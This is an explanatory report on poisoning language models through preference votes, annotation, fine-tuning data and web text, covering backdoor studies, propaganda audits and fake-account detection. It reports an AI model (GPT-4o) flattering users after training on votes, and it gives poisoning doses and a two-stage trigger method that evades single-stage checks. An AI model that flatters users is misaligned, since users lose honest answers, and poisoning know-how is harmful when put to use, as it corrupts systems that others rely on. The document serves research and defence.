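To reverse the larger vote, the operator would need 201 false votes instead of five. Both numbers are roughly a fifth of the honest votes, but on a rarely rated subject that is only a handful of people, which makes those subjects the most vulnerable. An annotator who would otherwise have voted honestly does twice the damage by switching sides, because the switch takes one vote from A and gives one to B. A hundred switched votes would turn 600 to 400 into a tie.

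A real reward model learns from the text rather than keeping a separate tally for every pair of answers. Votes about one water filter therefore also affect its scores for others, and honest votes on related subjects offer some protection. Thumbs-up votes apply to single answers, not pairs, so developers need a different formula to use them directly.

### Dishonest annotators

Rando and Tramèr (2023) investigated how much damage a dishonest annotator could do in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. In the Anthropic dataset, the same person chose each prompt and ranked the two answers. Rando and Tramèr added a trigger to some of the prompts and swapped their labels, so that the more harmful answer counted as the better one. They then trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They first produced a reward model, then used *proximal policy optimization*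 (PPO), in which the assistant writes new answers and learns from their scores.

The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 pairs, cut its accuracy at scoring the safe answer above the harmful one from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present, which is worse than guessing. Without the trigger, it stayed accurate even when 10% of the data was poisoned.

The finished assistant was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor survived both steps only when about 5% of the labels were false, or roughly 2,100 pairs. The annotator labels the answers collected at the start but has no control over what the assistant writes during PPO. A poisoned reward can reinforce a harmful answer only if the assistant produces one. Less poison was enough when the models trained on the data more times or when the attack covered a single harmful topic.

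Developers have since adopted direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model, so a false label affects the assistant directly. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested whether this makes poisoning easier, using the same dataset and versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma with about 7 billion parameters. They had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs gave Llama 2 an average score of 3.42 after five passes through the data, about the same as poisoning 4% of pairs picked at random.

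The smaller dose worked because the team had selected the most influential pairs. To find them, they trained a model on the entire clean dataset, which an outsider voting through a chatbot cannot do. The most influential pairs also varied by model, and those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two. When the team picked pairs at random, the attack on DPO needed 4% to 5% of the data to be poisoned, about as much as Rando and Tramèr had needed with PPO.

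Attacks without a trigger needed far more poisoned data. Poisoning 25% of the data with selected pairs had about the same effect as poisoning 50% at random, and even randomly placed backdoors worked better than selected poison without a trigger. This is probably because, as with web text, honest data contradicts a planted bias but not a backdoor. The attacks without a trigger aimed to make a model harmful in general, so many honest labels contradicted them.

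The aims of preference poisoning also vary. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes experiments in which poisoned preferences made models less truthful, and others in which they made models more vulnerable to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

### Planting a claim with votes alone

A chatbot user has less control than an annotator. Hillel and colleagues list three reasons developers have treated user votes as low-risk: honest votes dilute false ones, preference training seemed to change a model's tone but not its knowledge, and users cannot write the answers they vote on. Their experiments cast doubt on all three reasons.

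Users can influence what a model writes through their prompts. Hillel and colleagues found that prompts could get a model to make a false claim in some answers and a true one in others, which let a user approve only the false ones. GPT-5 made the false claim in 43% of their trials. They used GPT-5 only to check this prompting step, and trained two open models with about 7 billion parameters, Zephyr and Qwen 2.5, on simulated feedback.

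Their standard dataset had 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public feedback collection. One false claim described an invented animal as real. When the model had to choose between that claim and a statement that the animal doesn't exist, it chose the claim 5% of the time before training and 65% afterwards. Its score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same.

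Diluting the poisoned examples with ordinary ones gave little protection. In an experiment with false financial news, the poisoned answer won about 34% of the time before the attack, because small models often get such questions wrong. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, it won 73% of the time. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes on other subjects do not cancel the false votes because the false votes all push the model in one direction, while the others push it in unrelated directions.

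The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It kept giving its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news after training on datasets of up to 5,000 examples, with as much as 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the false content appeared in only 16% of answers. A company would probably notice if half the feedback it trained on were poisoned.

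Code was an exception. With just 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote a planted security flaw into 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues' explanation is that the model had already seen both safe and unsafe ways to write that code, so the votes only had to shift its choice, whereas a new fact had to overcome its existing knowledge. By the same reasoning, a preference for a real brand of water filter might be easier to plant than a fact about an invented animal, though they did not test brands.

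Hillel and colleagues also repeated the invented-animal experiment with DPO. Their main method, KTO, learns from approval or disapproval of single answers, much like thumbs-up votes. With DPO, the poison showed up in only 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. These effects are far smaller than their main results, though they call them comparable. So DPO may be easier than PPO to poison with a trigger, but it seems to resist this kind of vote better than KTO does.

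Hillel and colleagues describe an attack by a single user, but forty accounts could produce the same 200 votes by casting five each. Finding those accounts would take the kind of search that websites already run for rigged votes.

### Opinions planted through example answers

A dishonest contractor, or anyone whose contributions end up in a public fine-tuning dataset, can supply example answers for supervised fine-tuning without having to coax them out of the model. Souly and colleagues planted their fine-tuning backdoors by supplying such answers.

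In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) planted an opinion instead. They built datasets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 (2%) were hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden and the rest were passages from books. After five passes through the data on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum for bias.

The team also fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models generally learned harmful behaviour faster than smaller ones, although Google's Gemma 2 models showed the opposite trend. A developer therefore cannot count on a bigger model to be more robust.

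This is the clearest evidence that a small fine-tuning set can carry a planted bias with no trigger, but the conditions favoured the attack. Passages from books contain little that would contradict a claim about Biden, so there was almost no competing data to offset the poison, just as there are few genuine ratings to offset false votes on a rarely rated product. The experiments also stopped after fine-tuning, whereas a commercial assistant goes through further training that might remove the bias.

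### Small doses at two stages

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what those further rounds do to a backdoor. They used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. They first fine-tuned each model on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 4,500 harmful requests with refusals. They poisoned some of the refusal examples by adding a trigger to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer.

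They then gave the models preference training on the same Anthropic dataset the earlier teams had used, with either DPO or a reward model and PPO. At this stage they poisoned pairs by adding the trigger and swapping the preferred and rejected answers. They measured success as the share of harmful requests containing the trigger that the finished model complied with.

Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning. Clean preference training of either kind then reduced the success rate to near zero in every model. A developer who tested the finished model would conclude that the poison was gone.

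But adding poisoned examples to the preference data as well brought the backdoor back. The study's percentages are hard to compare because they are shares of different datasets. For example, 0.5% of the 4,500 refusals is about 22 examples, or less than 0.1% of the whole fine-tuning set, but 0.5% of the preference data is about 212 pairs. The table converts the results for the smallest Qwen model with DPO into numbers of items, assuming the team used all 42,537 preference pairs.

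| Poisoned refusals | Poisoned preference pairs | Total items | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 (4%) | 0 | 180 | 0% |
| 0 | 638 (1.5%) | 638 | 92.8% |
| 22 (0.5%) | 425 (1%) | 447 | 100% |
| 90 (2%) | 212 (0.5%) | 302 | 60.8% |

The third row shows the benefit of splitting the poison. Sanderson and colleagues treat it as equal in size to the second row because both add up to 1.5%, but it contains almost a third fewer items. Their comparison with the last row errs in the other direction, describing 2% plus 0.5% as a larger budget that achieved less, although it contained fewer items.

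With DPO, poisoning two stages was more efficient, but poisoning one could also succeed. Poisoning only the preference data, at 2% of pairs, raised the attack's success rate to 100%. These pairs were chosen at random rather than hand-picked as in the earlier study, so the result is better evidence that DPO is vulnerable to an ordinary contributor.

With PPO, the attack needed both stages. Poisoning 5% of the preference data, about 2,100 pairs, had almost no effect alone, and the same was true of the poisoned refusals. Together they produced a working backdoor in the larger models. Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion", because testing either stage by itself makes the pipeline look safe.

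Some details are uncertain. The text describes the smallest Qwen model as entirely resistant to the combined attack with PPO, but a chart labelled with that model's name shows the attack working. The finding that poisoning the preferences alone fails rests mostly on the same chart, though a separate test on Llama, with 3% of the preference pairs poisoned, also supports it.

The boost came from using the same trigger at both stages. When the triggers were different, as they would be with unrelated attackers, each had its own effect and the later one dominated when both appeared in a prompt. The danger is therefore one operator who can reach both datasets, for example through annotation work and user votes. This operator would also be hard to notice, because the two datasets may come from different suppliers and go through separate checks.

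Sanderson and colleagues also trained Llama with fine-tuning, DPO and PPO in sequence. Clean DPO largely suppressed a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, and poisoned preferences in the PPO stage could no longer revive it. When the DPO data was poisoned instead, the backdoor lasted through PPO. A clean stage can therefore protect the model, but only against earlier poison.

Some newer training methods don't use preference data. They score answers with fixed rules, such as whether a calculation is correct, and Sanderson and colleagues note that this keeps false preferences out of the training. The method doesn't work for questions such as which water filter to recommend, because no fixed rule can score the answers.

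### When honest votes changed ChatGPT

User ratings seem to have shifted a deployed model in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, though nobody intended this. The update added a reward based on users' votes, along with more recent data and changes to the model's memory, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes the votes probably contributed to the flattery because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

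Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured flattery, and the company went ahead. Its user trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of signal that had helped to cause the flattery, so the trial was unlikely to reveal it.

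OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

The episode shows that ratings can affect a model used by the public and that a company's usual tests can miss the result. It is weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI, and a few hundred fake accounts could not have produced a general tendency across their votes. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the votes contributed.

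A bias that an attacker planted on a narrow subject would be harder to notice. Flattery can appear in almost any conversation, and OpenAI still needed two days of public use to recognise the problem. A preference for one brand of water filter would appear only when somebody asked about water filters.

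## The case that the danger is overstated

The evidence so far comes from GPT-4o, which began to flatter its users without anyone attacking it, and from researchers who poisoned their own models. The researchers chose how much poisoned data to use, put it directly into the training set and usually stopped training soon after the poisoned stage. Someone running a real campaign has none of these advantages. Skeptics think this explains why there is so little public evidence of a campaign changing the weights of a leading model.

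Skeptics first point out that little of the poisoned text would survive. If each comment has a 0.13% chance of entering the training data, an attacker has to post about 770 comments, on average, to get one in. Its effect then has to last through post-training, which removed most of the planted brand preferences from Graf and colleagues' bigger models. The backdoors that need only a few hundred documents do simple things, such as producing gibberish or switching languages. Someone who ran fake accounts for two years would probably want more than that, such as making a chatbot recommend a product or repeat a false story about a war. The evidence that ordinary web comments can do this to a finished chatbot is weak.

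The operator also can't see whether the poisoning is working, because developers keep their data filters secret and a new model may appear many months after the comments. The contractor who praises water filters doesn't know whether the last thousand comments had any effect, and so can't learn from failure.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) gives some idea of how real propaganda fares under these conditions. DFRLab, a research unit of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, searched Common Crawl for pages from several known operations. It then gave Meta's large open model Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model continued with the rest. It used the version without post-training because post-training can hide what a model has memorized.

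Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, but Llama could not reproduce any of the text that DFRLab tried. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, runs sites whose article pages load their text with a script that the crawler does not run, so Common Crawl saved those pages without the text. But the sites also carry paid press releases that the crawler can read, and Llama reproduced one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN almost verbatim. Llama also completed, almost word for word, a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had saved at least 17 times that year.

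DFRLab concludes that success varies greatly and often depends on chance. However, a model can pick up a claim without memorizing the article that made it, so the failures don't prove that Doppelgänger had no effect. A model that recites an RT article also won't necessarily present the article's claims as true when asked about them.

### How later training wears down an effect

A simple example with invented numbers shows why erosion matters so much to a slow campaign. Suppose a developer updates a chatbot every month, and each update keeps 90% of the effect of earlier poison. The campaign adds one unit of effect a month, where a unit is the effect a month's poison would have on a clean model.

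**effect after this update = 0.9 × effect after the last update + 1**

Suppose a poisoning campaign adds one unit of effect at each monthly update, and each update also removes 10% of the effect already there. The effect is 1 after the first update, 1.9 after the second and 2.71 after the third. Growth slows because the loss increases with the total, and the effect levels off near ten units, where each update removes as much as the campaign adds. After *n* updates the effect is 10 × (1 − 0.9^*n*), or about 6.5 units after ten months and 8.8 after twenty. If the campaign then stops, the effect shrinks by 10% with each update.

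More generally, if each update keeps a share *r* and the campaign adds *u* units, the ceiling is *u*/(1 − *r*). This ceiling is very sensitive to *r*, as the table shows for *u* = 1.

| Share kept at each update | Ceiling, in units | Updates to reach 90% of the ceiling | Updates to lose half the effect after the campaign stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | 22 | 7 |
| 99% | 100 | 230 | 69 |

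Skeptics emphasize the ceiling column. If each update keeps 90% of the earlier effect, a campaign that adds one unit a month levels off at 10 units. If it takes 15 units to change the chatbot's answers noticeably, that campaign will never succeed, even over decades. The operator would have to add more than 1.5 units a month, which requires more accounts or busier ones.

But the calculation applies only to a model that its developer keeps updating. When a developer trains a new model from scratch, the web archive still contains the old comments, so the full two years of poison affects the model, and that effect starts to erode only during post-training.

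The share kept probably also differs between kinds of poison, because clean training has little effect on a behavior that its examples never touch. An effect can even seem to vanish and then return, as when a small dose at a second stage revived Sanderson and colleagues' backdoors. The equation can't represent this, because in it an effect of zero contributes nothing later. The real value of *r* for a commercial chatbot isn't public, so nobody outside the companies can say which row of the table is closest.

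### Tay and Gmail's spam filter

The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot happened quickly. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was supposed to learn from its conversations. Within a day, users had it posting racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users but didn't say how many accounts were involved. In some of the worst posts, Tay was repeating a user's words on request, which requires no learning, so it is unclear how much of the episode was data poisoning. Anyone on Twitter could see the results, so nobody needed a special detection method.

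Attacks on Gmail's spam filter are a clearer example. The filter learns partly from users who report that a message is or isn't spam. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) described how some of the most advanced spammer groups reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate, hoping the filter would learn to let similar messages through. Google detected at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein did not say how many accounts took part or whether the filter's decisions changed.

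This was deliberate poisoning of a working commercial system, and the spammers had an obvious reason to keep trying. They could see fairly soon whether their messages were getting through, unlike someone who plants comments for a future language model. But the attempts on record are the large ones, and a group that misreported a few messages a day through many accounts might not have appeared in Google's count.

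### A poisoned model or a poisoned search result

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, which is called *retrieval*. The system copies text from the pages it finds into the model's input, and the model uses that text for a single answer without any change to its weights. Someone who plants a false page for the search to find has therefore poisoned a search result without poisoning the model.

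People often confuse poisoned search results with poisoned training data. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes on a fake article ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. Schneier's title refers to training data, but the article can't have gone through crawling, filtering and pretraining in a day. Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, reports that a Reddit group with 46,000 followers got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A false search summary isn't evidence that any model's weights had changed.

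The simplest way to tell whether a false claim came from search or training is to ask the same question with search switched off. If the claim disappears, it probably came from a search result, but if it remains, the model may have learned it in training. This test is best run through a developer's interface, where the tester can also leave out stored memories and other material a consumer app might add.

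Dates provide a second check, since a model can't have learned from training about an event that happened after its training data ended. A tester can also block the suspect website and ask again, and if the answer improves, the site was influencing the search. DFRLab points out that blocking is also a remedy, because a company can block a bad domain when its chatbot answers questions but can't use a block to remove what the model has already learned.

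None of these tests is conclusive. Without search, a model may refuse to answer or invent a falsehood, which can happen to match a propagandist's. The two kinds of poisoning can also work together if a model with a planted bias gives more weight to search results that agree with that bias. The best evidence would come from training two models that differ only in whether their data includes the suspect pages. Researchers can do that with small models, but only a large developer can afford it for a leading one.

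### The Pravda network

The dispute over whether propagandists are already poisoning chatbots is mostly about the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. The network started in April 2022, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025). Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, identified it in 2024, according to Odessa Journal's *Russia is introducing disinformation into chatbots and AI services worldwide*.

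The network spreads its material over websites instead of user accounts. The American Sunlight Project (2025), a group that studies disinformation, counted 182 domains and subdomains, which it describes as largely identical and automated. It estimates that they publish at least 3 million articles a year. The sites copy this material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

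All this output attracts few readers. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the sites. The American Sunlight Project concluded in February 2025 that the network appeared to be designed to flood language models with propaganda, which others call "LLM grooming". It inferred this from how the sites work, since nobody has published instructions from the people who run them.

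Links to the network's sites also appeared on Wikipedia, which many developers use for training. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 pages in 44 languages, almost half of them on the Russian Wikipedia. Individual editors added these links, but it is unclear from the count whether they worked for the network or were careless about sources.

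In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether the propaganda was reaching chatbot users by asking ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder's breakdown, they debunked the claims in 48% of answers and gave no clear verdict in 18%.

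Sadeghi and Blachez also quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who became a propagandist in Moscow. He told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives, "we can actually change worldwide AI." This is good evidence that someone wanted to do so, but it doesn't show that training on Pravda articles caused the answers in the audit. Sadeghi and Blachez themselves describe the network as infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data".

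### The data-void reply

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, offered a different explanation. When a chatbot searches for a subject on which little reliable information is available, called a *data void*, it may use a Pravda article simply because it finds nothing better.

Researchers tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on 22 April 2025 with 13 prompts. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three were about well-known falsehoods that major news outlets had already debunked, and five were about very specific claims from Pravda sites. The researchers entered each prompt into each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

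Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8%, linked to a Pravda site, nearly all of them from Copilot, and four of them used the link to support the falsehood. All 34 came from the NewsGuard prompts or the very specific ones, and none from the three prompts about widely debunked claims, as the data-void explanation predicts.

Alyukov and colleagues also criticized NewsGuard's audit. They said NewsGuard had not published its full list of prompts or its scoring rules, had relied on obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and had counted some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation as repeating it. These are serious problems if the 33% figure is used to measure what ordinary users see.

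The reply also has weaknesses. About a third of the answers that linked to Pravda without supporting its claims still gave it undue credibility by presenting it as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. Alyukov and colleagues also call their study preliminary and say they could not rule out other causes, such as a chatbot making up a false answer.

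The study's main test can't separate grooming from data voids. It assumes that successful grooming would make Pravda links appear in answers to all kinds of prompts. But a chatbot usually gets its links from a search, so they reveal little about the model's weights. A bias planted through training would probably also be strongest on obscure subjects, because there is less honest text to contradict it. Obscure prompts would therefore cause more trouble under either explanation.

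A data void can also be part of an attack. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes how a false story can saturate fringe websites until AI systems that summarize the web repeat it. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network works this way, because it copies pro-Kremlin material of every kind instead of concentrating on neglected subjects. That is a reasonable argument about the network's aims, but a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids even if nobody chose them.

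### Newer audits

Chatbots still repeated propaganda in 2026 audits, although most of their answers rejected it. In January, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), using ten false claims from the news, not all of which came from Russia.

*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a test by the British think tank Demos. Demos took 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, and asked five companies' models about them in English, French and German. In the test, 31% of the answers dealt with the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions. Some of the models were old or small, and OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model that was never the public version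 of ChatGPT.

The most careful comparison is *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the American broadcaster NPR. In July, NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They asked six chatbots with web access these questions.

| Audit | What the researchers tested | Result |
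|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 chatbots, 15 stories from the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 chatbots, 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims | 5% supported the claim |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 chatbots, 10 false claims in the news | More than 28% repeated the claim |
| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien, July 2026 | 5 companies' models, 50 claims from one sanctioned group | 16.6% served the propaganda, 52% rejected or debunked it |
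| NPR, July 2026 | 6 chatbots, 15 state-backed falsehoods | About three-quarters debunked the claim |

The rows don't form a trend, because the teams chose different claims and scored the answers differently. For example, NPR counted an answer as a failure to debunk if it opened by accepting a false claim and expressed doubt only later.

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. It counted a search as a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. By this standard, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Using a search engine instead of a chatbot would therefore not have been safer. Google fairly objected that such questions are rare in normal use, but an operator who targets a narrow subject needs to reach only the people who ask about it.

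These audits reveal little about training. One of NPR's questions was about a monastery in Ukraine that Russia shelled in June 2026, only weeks before the test. The chatbots almost certainly relied on web searches to answer it, and all six correctly rejected the claim that Ukraine was responsible. Retrieval can therefore protect users from false claims as well as expose them to some. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR that his research had found more errors where there were many questionable sources and few reliable ones, which fits the data-void explanation.

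Earlier changes to chatbots also suggest that their misinformation comes from retrieval. Between August 2024 and September 2025, developers gave many chatbots web access and made them less likely to decline a question. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that these changes made the chatbots more useful for some prompts but amplified misinformation.

### Evidence from the training data

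No one yet knows whether Pravda has affected any model's weights. DFRLab found only 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024, but about 40,000 a year later. If these pages passed the Olmo filters at the 7.2% rate that Graf and colleagues measured for ordinary pages with comments, nearly 2,900 would remain. This is only an illustration, because news articles may pass at a different rate, and removing duplicates should eliminate many of the network's copied articles.

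DFRLab could not run its completion test on the Pravda network because the test needed a large open model without post-training, and the training data for the one it used ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab still predicts that the articles will "almost certainly" skew future models. That may be right, but nobody has tested it. DFRLab's claim that only a full retraining can remove poison from the weights is too strong, since clean post-training has suppressed some planted effects in experiments, though it did not always erase them.

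Developers can also exclude known propaganda websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains how its team filters Russian state propaganda from the training data, citing domains that Latvia's media regulator has restricted. The team also filters Russian-language text by topic, because Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects. This approach suits a network with known addresses, but it would not catch forty accounts that praise a water filter on respectable blogs.

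The strongest recent evidence that propaganda can reach a commercial model's weights comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which combines six studies. The researchers found media coordinated by the Chinese state in open training collections, ran pretraining experiments and audited commercial models. The commercial models answered questions about China's government and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English.

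The team also compared countries and found that models were more favorable to governments when used in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation, which is why they examined China in more detail. They write in Good Authority that none of their studies proves the claim alone, but that together the studies make a compelling case.

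This makes it hard to argue that filtering and post-training always remove propaganda. But a government that controls a country's media, unlike an operator with a few hundred accounts, can produce much of the text in a language and suppress text that would contradict it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that state media supplied as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. By comparison, the lowest dose in Graf and colleagues' experiments was 0.001%. A skeptic can accept the findings about state media and still doubt that a small covert campaign would work.

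Lakera, an AI security company, describes a 2025 case in which instructions hidden in public code poisoned a DeepSeek model that someone had fine-tuned on that code. If the report is accurate, such attacks have happened outside laboratories. But the report is second-hand, and a model fine-tuned on contaminated code is a much easier target than the original model.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, feeds crawlers faulty text and code and openly aims to damage AI models. Futurism reports that the project's members work for major American AI companies, citing a source who spoke to The Register, a technology news site. Red Hot Cyber, also citing The Register, reports that five people are involved. They ask website owners to link to their pages, so the number of participating sites matters more than the number of accounts, but there is no reliable public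 count of those sites.

The finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor inspired Poison Fountain, but it doesn't transfer easily to what the project is doing. The project aims to make models write worse code in general, without a trigger, so every working program in the training data counteracts the poison.

Some evidence does support Poison Fountain's approach. In the study of anti-AI communities on Reddit, most of the project's faulty code passed a public filter, and crawlers collect almost anything. In an experiment presented in slides for the IETF, an internet standards body, researchers set up a website for a company that did not exist. The site answered a billion requests in five months, most of them from five bots. But neither result shows that a developer trained on such pages or that any model became worse. Also, no one had to detect Poison Fountain, because its members told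 the press about it.

### How much the lack of known cases proves

The skeptics' weakest argument is that a successful campaign would have become public by now. Tay posted its abuse on Twitter, the spammers sent Gmail false reports on a massive scale, Pravda publishes millions of articles, and Poison Fountain sought publicity. People running a slow campaign try to avoid this kind of attention. If they succeeded, users might see only that a chatbot mildly preferred one brand.

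The lack of any known case is more reassuring if a successful campaign would probably have become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a covert campaign has changed a leading model. If a success had a 90% chance of becoming public, the lack of a known case should lower that estimate to about 9%. If the chance was only 10%, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. These numbers are invented, but the lower chance of disclosure seems closer to the truth. A developer would have to test for bias on the right subject, trace it to coordinated accounts and then publish an embarrassing result. OpenAI had no release test even for flattery, which affected conversations of every kind.

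This reply only weakens the skeptics' argument from silence. It gives no reason to think a covert campaign has worked, and it doesn't address their points about filtering and erosion. Better evidence could come from large open models trained on more recent data. DFRLab expects that Pravda's articles are only now entering the training data of capable ones, and researchers could then run the completion test they were unable to run on Llama.

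## Watching accounts for coordination

The company that hosts the accounts can look for signs that one operator controls many of them long before anyone can test the model trained on their comments and votes. It can do this even if every comment is plausible and every vote could be honest. Forty accounts that praise the same water filter, for example, may share an internet connection, appear on the same blogs or pay with the same card. Keeping accounts separate takes money and effort, so operators tend to reuse the same resources.

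### Why accounts are easy to multiply

Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* gave the problem its name. He studied peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers share work without a company in charge. Many of these networks guard against false results by giving the same task to several computers, but this fails if one attacker is posing as all of them.

A network can make newcomers prove that they have their own resources, for example by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. Douceur showed that an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest member can still pass as ten members. If the network tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can pass as any number of members, because the same computer can take every test. Members would also have to run their tests at the same time as each other, or the attacker could show different identities to different testers.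 Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't help either, because an attacker with enough identities to vouch for one newcomer can vouch for an unlimited number. Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority that vouches for each identity, except under unrealistic assumptions.

Websites and chatbot companies could act as that authority, but many check little more than an email address. A rule of one vote per account then gives an operator as many votes as he has addresses. On a rarely rated subject, very few false votes can change the result, as when five overturned an honest vote of 12 to 8.

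Douceur also warned about systems that rely on an indirect sign of identity, such as an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). An unrelated change in how networks assign addresses can make that sign useless.

### Trust spread through friendships

Someone who runs fake accounts on a social network can link them to each other freely, but can link them to real people only if those people accept. In *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues based SybilRank on this difference. It ranks accounts by how likely they are to be fake.

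The network's staff first verify a few accounts by hand, and SybilRank divides a fixed amount of trust among them. In each round, every account splits its trust equally among its friends and receives a share of theirs. If this went on long enough, every account, including the fakes, would end up with the same trust per friend, so SybilRank stops early, when trust has spread among the real accounts but little has crossed the few friendships that lead to fake ones. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, so that an account can't raise its rank just by adding more.

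Cao and colleagues illustrate this with five real accounts and four fakes, with a single friendship linking the two groups. They start with 648 units of trust, split between two of the real accounts. After four rounds, the real accounts have between 30 and 48 units per friend and the fakes have between 5 and 18 (calculated from their totals). If the rounds continued until the amounts settled, all nine accounts would have 27 units per friend.

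The team then ran SybilRank on Tuenti, at the time Spain's largest social network, with 11 million users and 1.4 billion friendships. They inspected the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts, all of which were fake, and sampled accounts further up the list. About 90% of the lowest 200,000 were fake. Tuenti had been relying on user reports, and only about 5% of the reported accounts its staff inspected were fake. The team estimated that staff could find 180,000 fakes in 570 hours with SybilRank, compared with 10,300 hours with user reports.

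Above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, the share of fakes fell sharply to about 50% and then 10%. Some fakes ranked higher because they had befriended many real people. Tuenti kept the total number of fakes confidential, so outsiders can't tell what share SybilRank missed.

*Íntegro* (2017) points out that attackers can befriend many real users with simple social tricks, which undermines the assumption behind SybilRank. The Íntegro system therefore also predicts which real users are likely to accept fake friends. Boshmaf (2016) reports that the system was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank when Tuenti deployed it.

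Both systems work poorly on new accounts because these have few friends, whether they are real or fake. The SybilRank team left very recent users out of its ranking. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a Facebook system that can classify an account after only a few friend requests. It uses data on whom the account sends requests to and how those people respond, since people respond differently to fake accounts than to real ones.

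Friendships are of little use for most training data, though, because people who comment on blogs or rate a chatbot's answers usually have no friend list on the service. A defender has to link their accounts by their behavior instead.

### The same targets at the same times

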